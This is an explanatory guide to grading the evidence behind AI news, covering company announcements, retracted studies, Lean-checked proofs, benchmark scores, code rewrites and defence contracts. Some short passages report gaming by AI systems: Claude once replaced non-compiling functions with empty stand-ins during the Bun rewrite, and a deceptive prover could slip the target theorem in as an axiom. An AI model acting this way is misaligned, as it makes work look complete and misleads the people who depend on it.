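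GRADE is good at exposing weak comparisons like Klarna's. The company compared how long customers took to finish their business before and after it introduced the assistant, without assigning customers at random, so the evidence that the assistant saved time would start at "low". It would probably fall to "very low" because it came from one company that had an interest in the result and published no details. But GRADE doesn't help with the simpler question of whether the assistant existed. Most AI headlines rest on one result or none, and nearly all would end up at "very low", including some that are obviously true.

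### Technology readiness levels

NASA engineers began developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s to keep immature technology out of spacecraft. The scale now has nine levels. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions. A technology reaches level 9 when the finished system has worked in actual use, which for NASA means a successful mission.

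AI news coverage often blurs the difference between a system that does well on a test and one that people can depend on, and this scale helps separate them. A model that passes a written medical exam is a long way from level 9 for treating patients. Klarna's assistant had reached level 9 within a month, in the sense that customers were using it for real problems.

However, the levels describe the technology, not the evidence for it, so a company can give itself a 9 that looks the same as a 9 from an independent engineer. They also don't measure how well a system works compared with the alternative, and the claim about the 700 agents is a comparison of that kind. A general-purpose model's level means little without a stated use, because the same chatbot can be at level 9 for drafting emails and level 4 for handling insurance claims.

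A high level also doesn't mean that a technology will spread. Concorde was a proven aircraft that carried paying passengers for 27 years, but only 14 entered airline service.

### Four grades for AI news

A scale for grading AI news has to be quick to use and has to work on single items, including very weak ones. The working scale below has four grades, based on what people have done to establish a claim. The example used for each grade is the claim that a model solved a set of mathematics problems.

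| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Someone independent, or a machine, has checked it | Proof-checking software accepts the solutions |
| Documented | Others can inspect the method or an original record | The company publishes the problems and the model's full answers |
| Asserted | Someone placed to know has said so | A researcher on the project says that the model solved them |
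| Speculative | Someone has inferred, predicted or heard it | A newsletter writer guesses it from a job advertisement |

Nobody has tested how consistently people apply these grades. They are worded this way because Samet's captains could not agree on what "possibly true" meant. Two readers who disagree about whether to believe Klarna can still agree that it published no method. Samet wanted officers to replace the code with a single number, the probability that a report is true. That probability is a good final judgment, but it also depends on the base rate, and people who disagree about the base rate can still agree on a grade.

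Before grading an item, a searcher turns its headline into a checkable claim, because a headline like "AI is transforming customer service" is too vague to grade.

The next step is to find the primary source. If the earliest article that can be found names no document and describes no witness, the claim is speculative, however many other articles repeat it.

The searcher then asks who observed what is being reported. An engineer who ran a test was in a position to know the result, but a chief executive may only have heard about it, and an investor who describes it on a podcast may have heard about it from the chief executive. Predictions are always speculative because nobody has observed the future, but they can still be likely. For example, "OpenAI will release another model next year" is speculative but almost certain to come true.

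The next question is whether anyone else can check the claim. If they can, the claim is documented. It becomes verified only when someone independent checks it, a difference people often overlook. Publishing code makes a result checkable, but most published code is probably never rerun by anyone outside the team.

Finally, the searcher compares the claim with the observation behind it. A mismatch between them is the same problem as studies of the wrong patients in GRADE. For example, a company that measured how quickly its assistant closes a chat has not measured whether the customer's problem was solved. The searcher can either narrow the claim to fit the observation or give the broader claim a lower grade.

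The flow diagram did not help Army officers, so the questions alone will probably not help much either. They are more useful if the searcher logs the answers with the grade. If a grade turns out to be badly wrong, the searcher can then see whether the mistake was, for example, in identifying the source or in judging how close the observation was to the claim.

A source's track record belongs in a separate list, because it builds up over many reports. Samet recommended keeping such a record even after abolishing the letter, and suggested a separate record for each kind of information a source provides. A trade website, for example, may be right about nearly every funding round but wrong about half of its technical claims.

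### One announcement, three claims

The first claim in the Klarna story is the company's statement that it was running an AI assistant that answered its customers. Customers in 23 countries could check this by opening the app and talking to the assistant, so the claim was documented on the day of the announcement. It was verified as soon as an outsider tried the assistant and described what happened.

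The second claim is that the assistant worked as described, doing the job of 700 agents. Klarna was in a position to know, because it had the records of every chat. But it released neither the records nor its method for converting the number of chats into an equivalent number of agents, so the claim was asserted. The method matters a great deal because, if the assistant took the easy questions and people took the hard ones, two-thirds of the chats would have been much less than two-thirds of the work.

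The third claim is that such assistants will spread until they replace most customer-service staff within, say, five years. One company's first month is very little evidence for that, and the claim would have been speculative even if Klarna had published every chat.

A reader who gave the story a single grade would have had to choose between them. The most likely mistake is to treat the harder claims as supported by the easy one. The assistant plainly existed, so the whole story seemed solid, including the claim about the 700 agents.

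In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much emphasis on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would hire people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant. His statement is asserted evidence against the idea that the assistant was as good as the people it replaced, and it is somewhat more persuasive than the original announcement because he had little to gain by saying it. It has no bearing on whether the assistant existed in 2024. As evidence about customer service in general, it is as speculative as the announcement, since both describe only one company.

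### Do grades give false precision?

A sceptic could say that grading only puts tidy labels on guesses. The line between "asserted" and "documented" depends on how much detail counts as an inspectable method, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Once the label is in a table, readers forget that it was a judgement, and they may start doing sums with it, for example by treating three asserted reports as equal to one documented one.

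The sceptic is right about doing arithmetic with grades. Samet's captains agreed closely on the order of the codes but disagreed widely on the probabilities, and there is no reason to expect a newer scale to do better. Grades can show which of two items is stronger evidence for a claim but not how much stronger, so an average grade is meaningless.

People who refuse to grade evidence still judge it. They decide that one story seems solid and another seems thin, act accordingly, and a year later can't reliably remember what they thought, so they can't correct their judgements. Suppose they had instead kept a log, and it contained 40 asserted claims that have since been settled, 26 of which turned out to be true. That is 65%, and although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, it is a much better guide to the next asserted claim than a general feeling about company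 announcements. The log might also show that nearly all the false claims came from one kind of source.

This defence only works if the grades vary and somebody goes back to check them. A log in which three-quarters of the entries share a grade is no more useful than a pile of B2 reports. Much AI news probably does deserve "asserted", so a sentence explaining each grade is worth adding to help readers tell strong asserted items from weak ones.

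A searcher can also test their own consistency by regrading 20 old entries without looking at the first grades. Kelly and colleagues found that analysts who were inconsistent with one kind of code tended to be inconsistent with others too, so some people will need this test more than others. Having two colleagues grade the same entries is better still. Research on a different scheme for rating the quality of intelligence reports found that individual raters were unreliable even after training, while the combined ratings of at least three people were fairly dependable. When the three graders disagree about an AI story, they have often been grading different claims, and rewriting the claim may resolve the disagreement faster than arguing about the grade.

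## Grading research results and benchmark scores

A research paper deserves "documented" only if its description of a method leads to something a sceptical reader can examine, such as data, code, a named company or the steps of a proof. Almost every paper describes a method and so appears to qualify, but many don't meet this standard.

The grades below are starting points for claims that cover only what the researchers measured. A headline that claims more than that usually deserves a lower grade.

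| Item | Usual grade | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint that relies on private data | Asserted | The authors release the data |
| Preprint with public data and code | Documented | An outsider reruns the work |
| Peer-reviewed paper | The same as its preprint | An outsider reruns the work |
| Laboratory's score for its own model | Asserted | The laboratory publishes the questions, settings and answers |
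| Independent evaluation | Verified, for that model on that test | The developer chose the tasks or could block publication |
| Computer-checked proof | Verified, for the statement in the code | The code states a different theorem from the paper |

The table leaves out prestige, and a study from one of the world's leading economics departments is a good reason to do so.

### A study nobody could inspect

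In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a preprint about an AI tool that suggests recipes for new materials. He wrote that a large, unnamed American company had introduced the tool to 1,018 scientists. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data* lists the main results as 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations.

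The numbers spread within weeks. In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from November 2025, Dugan and Lahart describe a well-received seminar at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a citation in testimony to Congress and an item in *Nature*. The *Journal* itself had profiled Toner-Rodgers in December 2024. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds *The Economist*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress to the list. All of these relied on the same preprint, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

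In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to two MIT professors who had championed the work, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Elkan knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a valuable tool secret. Later that month Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com. The organisation found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

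On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned the paper. MIT's disciplinary committee wrote in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Corning and 3M later told the *Journal* that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Dugan and Lahart compared two drafts and found that the company's scientists worked in 421 teams in the April 2024 draft but 221 in the September one. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. He did not answer the reporters.

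A reader in December 2024 should have graded the study "asserted", because no reader could open the data, try the tool or call the company. The paper's long explanation of its method was not enough to justify "documented". A useful test is whether a hostile reader with plenty of time could show from the published material that the result is wrong. Elkan made progress only by asking whether the story was plausible.

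In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a physicist who works on computational materials science later listed warning signs in the retracted paper. A second-year student had written alone about a project that needed the cooperation of one of the world's largest research companies. The experiment supposedly began years before he started his doctorate. One tool handled materials that specialists model in very different ways, and nearly every measure of success gave a clear result. Checking any paper for such signs is useful, but they are easier to notice afterwards, and the physicist admits to having first taken the findings at face value. Many honest economists study companies they cannot name, so an unnamed company alone is weak evidence of trouble.

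MIT's statement is also only an assertion, because the review behind it is confidential. It is still persuasive because the committee had access to evidence that outsiders did not, and the university gained nothing by embarrassing itself.

The study should no longer affect any forecast about AI and science. It is not evidence that such tools fail, either, so a forecast that rose because of it should return to its earlier level. Only someone who recorded which forecasts the study had changed can make that correction. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an essay that had used the 44% figure as a sign of accelerating research, carried a correction the day after MIT's announcement. Most people who had picked up the figure from the news probably never revisited it.

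### What referees check and what they take on trust

Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. According to the physicist, it had apparently reached the "revise and resubmit" stage, which means referees had raised problems without rejecting it. Nobody knows whether the journal would have published it.

Journal referees do much the same job as conference reviewers. They consider whether the method could answer the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results, and whether the authors have overlooked earlier work. This catches a lot of exaggeration and many missing comparisons. But referees rarely rerun an analysis, and they generally assume that the authors did what they describe, so a carefully invented dataset can pass all these checks. Referees also disagree a great deal, as the NeurIPS experiments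 showed.

A published result can still be unreliable. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a study reporting that ChatGPT had large positive effects on students' performance. Other researchers cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over doubts about its reliability, as Computing reported in *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

An older case shows more clearly that attempts at reproduction can expose a problem long before a journal retracts the paper. In 2010 *Science* published a paper about bacteria that supposedly built arsenic into their DNA. Two teams tried to confirm the result and reported in 2012 that they could not. *Science* retracted the paper only in July 2025, 13 years after those reports, and Science News notes that nobody alleges misconduct.

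Repeating a study produces new evidence, whereas a referee only judges what the paper reports. The strength of that evidence depends on what is repeated. Rerunning the original code on the original data catches calculation errors. Collecting new data can also expose flukes and fabrication. For an AI model, the equivalent of collecting new data is testing it on new questions of the same kind. Outsiders can do this once the model is on sale, but not while it is still inside a laboratory. One failed replication does not prove the original result wrong, because the second team may have made the mistake.

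Publishing the data behind a result lets outsiders check it without running new experiments or asking permission. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The paper had passed peer review, but within months chemists elsewhere had worked through its published X-ray analyses and publicly argued that none of the materials was new.

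### When the paper contains all the evidence

Much of OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release was far better evidence than Toner-Rodgers's study ever was, though the release had few of the usual marks of credibility. An AI model had written the papers, no journal had reviewed them, and the publisher was a company that sells AI.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, announced results from an internal model in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, so all three withdrawals came from one mistake. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts,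 with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation.

Toner-Rodgers's paper described evidence that he kept elsewhere, whereas a mathematical proof is itself the evidence. A reader with enough expertise and patience can check a proof without having the author's data or trusting the author. An ordinary written proof therefore starts at "documented", whoever wrote it.

The starting grade should be no higher, because OpenAI itself cautioned that results without computer-checkable proofs might be wrong, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. In February 2026, the company attempted ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts responded, OpenAI thought that at least five attempts were probably right, but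 one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. That record is a poor guide to the October model's error rate, because the October model was newer. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722 manuscripts) is also a poor guide, because mathematicians cannot have read several hundred specialist papers in a day.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

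About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. If the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the author or find a referee. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

A reader still has to know what the code proves. The best guide is Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the language. It starts with whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. For example, two lines of Lean might appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and can't be proved, even though Lean accepts it as a statement.

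A translation that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Naskrecki's university lecture notes, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warn that a successful check can then certify the wrong theorem. Comparing the translated statement with the original can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them, and considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is sensible, because an error in a definition would quite likely have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

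Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release and finds that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The corollary is therefore graded as verified and the full conjecture as documented.

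Next, somebody has to run the code. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at all 13 million lines. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

The proof must also not assume the theorem it is meant to prove. Lean allows authors to add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and a careless or deceptive program could add the theorem itself. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, it confirms that the proof matches a separately written statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises readers to choose their checks based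 on whether they trust the author or suspect a trick. The kernel has had a bug and could have others, but independently written checkers reduce that risk. Xena says that outsiders had not yet run all these tests on many of OpenAI's papers, but that there is no reason to expect failures.

The latest example shows how to grade the claims in a headline separately. Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December 2026 address the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere, even in the fine structure that calculus depends on. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the claim that it is false is graded "verified". The papers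 also argue that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but Lean did not check that argument, so this second claim is graded "documented".

A proof checker cannot establish how the model found a proof or how often the model fails. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten difficult problems at a cost of less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not mention how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release was better in this respect. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed solutions or progress on roughly 9% of them (372). The 4,000 figure is asserted, even where the proofs are verified. For forecasting whether the next famous problem will be solved, the 9% is more useful than the 372, and it would also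 help to know how hard the other problems were.

Lean also cannot check whether a paper gives proper credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians complained that OpenAI had not met academic standards in its August papers. That complaint could be justified even if every theorem in the papers is true.

### What a benchmark score measures

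Very few AI results come with a proof. Most are benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes.

A laboratory that tests its own model usually chooses the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the rival models to compare it with. The score counts as asserted until the laboratory publishes enough for others to repeat the test. Laboratories' figures on how much AI speeds up their own research have the same weakness. The scores may still be accurate, and customers would soon notice a grossly inflated one, but they would not notice that the company had let its model try each question eight times.

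In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a score as the combined result of the model, the version of the test, the instructions or agent software, the computing budget, the grader and the date. A change in any of the other factors can change the score even if the model stays the same. One study that Costa cites gave the same set of answers to different AI graders and got different scores. "Better than humans" is just as ambiguous, because it depends on which people took the test, how long they had and whether they could use the same tools as the model.

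An independent evaluator removes the laboratory's incentive but not these other difficulties. As an example of good practice, Costa cites a May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). The centre fixed the agent software and the budget, used tasks the developer had not seen, and reported cost along with ability. A score from such a test is verified for that model under those conditions, but the claim that the model is good at the work the tasks represent needs a separate grade.

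### Many scores from few sources

Forecasters often plot scores against time or computing power and extend the line. Costa set out to do this, found that the public record would not support it, and published an audit of the record instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Anyone can download 35 of them, and the other 27 are closed.

Costa wanted to compare the computing power used to train each system with its task horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR gives AI agents tasks that take skilled people a known time and estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. All 35 open systems had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but only eight had a compute estimate and seven had both. The data are not missing at random, since no closed system from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate.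 A line through seven points cannot separate the effect of more computing power from that of better methods or more generous test conditions, even if it looks smooth.

Changes to a test can also distort the apparent rate of progress. Seven systems have scores on both the old and new versions of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the new scores rose 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones, with a plausible range of 1.02 to 1.39. An improvement that doubled the horizon on the old version would therefore multiply it by about 2.3 on the new one (2^1.206). A chart that joins old scores to new ones could show progress speeding up when only the test had changed. The size of this effect is very uncertain with only seven systems, but that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming it is zero.

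Costa then traced the audit's 71 substantive quantitative results, most of them benchmark scores, to 16 sources. METR's programme accounts for 52 of the results (73%), so the record is much less diverse than the number of sources suggests. To measure the concentration, Costa squares each source's share of the results and adds up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of equally represented sources that would be just as concentrated.

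If two sources each have half the results, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and 1 / 0.5 = 2, which matches the number of sources. In the audit, METR's share contributes 0.732², or about 0.536, and the other 15 sources together add about 0.006. The total is 0.542, and 1 / 0.542 is 1.85.

The 52 METR scores cover many different models, and using the same test for all of them makes the models easier to compare. But if METR's tasks happen to suit AI agents unusually well, all 52 scores share the error, so they are not 52 separate confirmations that horizons are growing. At least 35 of the 54 results that Costa files under "laboratory releases" must be METR's, because the other categories hold only 17 of the 71 results. The label therefore doesn't mean that AI companies were mostly grading themselves.

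The audit has a serious limitation, which Costa acknowledges. The 62 systems were chosen partly because they had the records needed for the planned comparison. Those records included METR's scores, so the selection probably raised METR's share. The 73% and the 1.85 apply to this collection, not to all AI research. Costa's own result is documented, since the preprint includes the data tables and the code that produced the figures.

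The calculation is also useful for a searcher's own log. If 30 of 40 entries trace back to one laboratory and the other ten to ten different sources, the effective number of sources is about 1.8, even if the headlines look varied.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Even a perfectly repeatable score may be a poor guide to how useful a model is. Costa notes that field experiments can measure productivity and quality at work, which laboratory scores cannot. Suppose that models A and B tie on an index that combines many benchmarks. A research group gives both models tasks from its own work, and its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. Model A averages 60% and model B averages 75%.

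If the group used enough tasks to rule out luck, this would be strong evidence against the claim that models with equal benchmark scores are equally useful, because one clear exception disproves it. It would be moderate evidence that model B is better at this kind of research, but weak evidence that it is better at legal work or customer service, because the group chose tasks that matter to its own staff.

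Hand grading depends on the graders' tastes, and another organisation could not easily repeat the test because its work and standards would differ. A model could grade faster, but models tend to favour their own output. For a forecast about what employers will do with AI, a small test on real tasks, graded by people who need the results, still deserves more weight than a few extra points on an index.

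### A checklist for a reported result

1. **Write down the narrowest claim the result could settle.** "Scored 80% on version 2 of this test" and "can do this job" need separate grades.
2. **Open the original.** Log it once, under the date of its first version.
3. **Find out where the evidence is.** It may be in the document itself, in public files or in private records. If nobody outside can reach it, the grade is "asserted", however famous the university.
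4. **Look for someone without a stake who has repeated the work.** Note whether they reran the code, gathered new data or only read the paper.
5. **For a score, record the conditions.** These include the exact model, the version of the test, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget, the grader and the people in any human comparison.
6. **For a computer-checked proof, compare the theorem in the code with the one in the headline.** Then check that somebody has run the code and looked at its axioms.
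7. **Ask how many attempts failed.** If the authors do not give a number, leave the success rate blank.
8. **Calculate the effective number of sources** before treating several results as agreement.
9. **Set a date to look for corrections and withdrawals,** and list the forecasts that would have to change back.

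## Grading deployed systems, contracts and company filings

A benchmark score, even a carefully checked one, does not show whether anyone uses the model or pays for it. Products, contracts and companies' regulatory filings are better evidence of both.

A product that customers can log in to exists, and somebody probably uses it. How well it works and how much human work goes on behind it are separate claims, as with Klarna's assistant.

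### Two code rewrites

In 2026 two software teams used AI agents to translate large programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Programmers had long advised against such rewrites because they could take years and give customers nothing new. Both teams work for companies that sell AI coding tools, so they had reason to exaggerate, but they published enough for outsiders to check some of their claims.

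In May, Anthropic's model Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), who created Bun, discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Even so, his report is a good model of what to look for. The team had written Bun's tests in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old program and the new one. The new program passed them all (60,624 on one version of Linux), and Sumner states that nobody skipped or deleted any. He gives the cost, about $165,000 at list prices, and describes what went wrong. When some functions would not compile, Claude at one stage replaced them with empty stand-ins. The rewrite also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

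Outsiders have checked some of these claims. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's public history, counts 6,755 saved changes, while Sumner gives 6,778. Sumner also wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had run on the new Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code. Bun had not yet released that version, which Sumner describes as the first in Rust. The claim that Anthropic shipped the rewrite to its customers is therefore verified. The claim that "barely anyone noticed" the switch is asserted, because only Anthropic sees most of the complaints.

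The 11 days cover only the work up to 14 May, when the tests passed and Sumner merged the code into the main project. The team had since put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review, but on 8 July ordinary users could still get it only as a preview.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the rewrite without AI. Few people are better placed to guess, but the estimate is speculative because nobody tried. It may also be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate for a rewrite can turn into more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old program. But Sumner also writes that the team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI, so using AI did not save three engineers' salaries for a year.

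GitHub claimed more than its evidence supported when it promoted its Copilot runtime migration. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes moving the software behind GitHub's coding agents into 800,000 lines of Rust. On X, GitHub credited the work to "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, compared that claim with Toub's full account and found that Toub led the work, while colleagues built some of the connecting code and reviewed the rest. Jovanović acknowledges giving his own video a similar headline. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, estimates the cost at about $120,000 for AI use plus roughly three weeks of Toub's time, which apparently leaves out his colleagues' work.

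InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also misreports the line count. It says GitHub migrated more than 800,000 lines from the old language, but that is the length of the new code. Line count is a poor measure of achievement anyway, since a clumsy translation can be longer than a good one.

Toub's team replaced one component at a time and put out 135 releases along the way. That is useful evidence of reliability, because customers ran the new parts for months and would have noticed serious failures. GitHub's speed figures are weaker evidence because they come from its own tests. The new software ran 3 to 6 times faster by default and 6 to 21 times faster in a mode that users have to switch on, though headlines may quote only the 21.

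These two cases are strong evidence that agents can rewrite a large program when there is a good way to check the result. They are much weaker evidence that agents can design new software because, as Engineer's Codex points out, the old program acts as a specification, and a new product has none. Neither case shows how often such rewrites fail.

### What a user count counts

OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026, in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A month later, PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced more than 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app. These figures don't show that Google has nearly caught up, because OpenAI counted users per week and Alphabet counted them per month.

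A product normally has more monthly users than weekly users, because the monthly count includes people who use it once and don't return for weeks. Suppose 600 million people use an app every week and another 400 million use it on one day a month. The app has 1 billion monthly users. In a typical week, only about 93 million of the occasional users open it (400 million × 7/30), so it has about 690 million weekly users.

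OpenAI's lead is therefore probably larger than the two figures suggest. But OpenAI's total covers all its products while Alphabet's covers a single app, which inflates OpenAI's apparent lead. Nobody outside the companies can work out the true gap. Both figures are asserted, and each company decides what counts as use, which may be as little as one quick question in a month.

Comparing a company's figures with its own earlier ones is safer, if it still counts the same thing. Gemini's monthly figure rose about 54% in a year, from 650 million to 1 billion. OpenAI's October 2025 figure of more than 800 million a week covered only ChatGPT, so the rise to 1.2 billion may partly reflect a broader definition.

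### The stages of a contract

Payment is better evidence of demand than a user count, because people try free products out of curiosity. But buyers commit gradually, and the press tends to report the largest number at the earliest stage.

| Stage | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Someone wants the deal to be known | Whether anybody has signed anything |
| Letter of intent | Both sides plan to negotiate a deal of this kind | Whether they will agree, since either can usually walk away |
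| Contract with a ceiling | The most the buyer can spend under it | How much the buyer will spend |
| Money obligated | The buyer has legally committed this sum | Whether the seller has done the work or received payment |
| Delivery | The buyer has accepted something | Whether it is any use |
| Renewal | A buyer who knows the product pays for more | Whether it is good or only hard to replace |

A renewal is the most informative stage for a claim about quality, and it gets the least coverage.

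### The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI

The US Defense Department publishes a list of its larger contracts each working day. Its *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) includes an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes of advanced AI for both combat and office work. The department valued the agreement at $200,000,000 and expected the work to finish in July 2026. At signing, it obligated (firmly committed) $1,999,998, which is 1% of the value reported in headlines.

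That share was not unusual for a first day. The same list includes a contract for new cockpit electronics in training aircraft, with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and about $8.8 million obligated, or 0.4%. The Navy obligated nothing on a research contract worth up to $467 million, because it commits funds with each order. But it obligated the full $28.3 million when it used an option in an existing contract to buy one more vessel. The exact term also matters, because a "letter contract" sounds like a letter of intent but is binding. Booz Allen Hamilton received one for up to $96 million, and the Navy obligated $30 million of it before the two sides had settled the final terms.

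OpenAI correctly described its agreement as a contract with a $200 million ceiling, but some of the coverage was less careful. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) reported that the department was paying $2 million up front. The $2 million was an obligation, which is a legal commitment to pay, and the payment may come much later. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* gave the completion date as July 2036, ten years late, so a reader who relied on it would have thought the Pentagon was planning a decade of work with OpenAI.

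Breaking Defense (2025) reported the obligation accurately and pointed out the short schedule. Many large Pentagon technology contracts spread their announced value over several years, but this one was due to end in about 13 months. In June 2025, a reader could reasonably have taken that as a sign that the department meant to spend quickly.

Later data supports the opposite conclusion. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal data on this agreement, was current to 31 March 2026. By then the department had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and increased the agreement's potential value by one dollar. More than nine months after signing, total obligations were still about $2.0 million.

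This is strong evidence against the claim that the Pentagon had committed $200 million to OpenAI by the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence that the department had lost interest. Officials may have bought OpenAI's products under other agreements, including secret ones, and a successful prototype can lead to a separate production contract. An extension without new money could mean that the work was late or the department wanted to keep its options open.

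HigherGov also lists the agreement at up to $1,999,999, a hundredth of the value in the department's notice. The database probably shows only the money officials had put into the agreement so far. Anyone who finds such a gap should log both figures with their dates.

In July 2025 the department made similar awards, of up to $200 million each, to Google, xAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) calls the amount a "ceiling" in its first paragraph but not in its title. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the awards did not oblige anybody to spend that sum. The awards do show that the department wanted to try several suppliers, which is decent evidence that it had not yet settled on one.

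### What became of Nvidia's letter of intent

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Many headlines described the investment as committed. In a quarterly filing that November, Nvidia warned investors that it might never reach a final agreement.

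According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), NVIDIA's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI became a $30 billion purchase of shares in early 2026. The letter of intent was good evidence that the companies wanted to work together, and they did, but the amount it gave was more than three times the size of the purchase.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reported on 15 August that a second plan, a proposed backstop for OpenAI, had shrunk from $250 billion to under $120 billion. A backstop is a promise to cover a cost if someone else cannot. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) put Nvidia's support for the first phase of a computing complex in Ohio at up to $105 billion. OpenAI had agreed to secure up to about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts due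 by 2028.

A log needs separate entries for Nvidia's share purchases and its guarantees, because Nvidia pays for shares at once but may never have to pay anything on a guarantee. Someone who followed only the headlines could easily conclude that Nvidia's $100 billion had fallen to $30 billion and then risen to $105 billion.

Two shrinking deals between the same two companies don't establish a base rate for AI deals in general. A searcher can start to build one by recording the sums announced, signed and spent for every large deal. After about 20 deals, the typical ratios between these sums would be a much better guide to the next deal than its announced figure.

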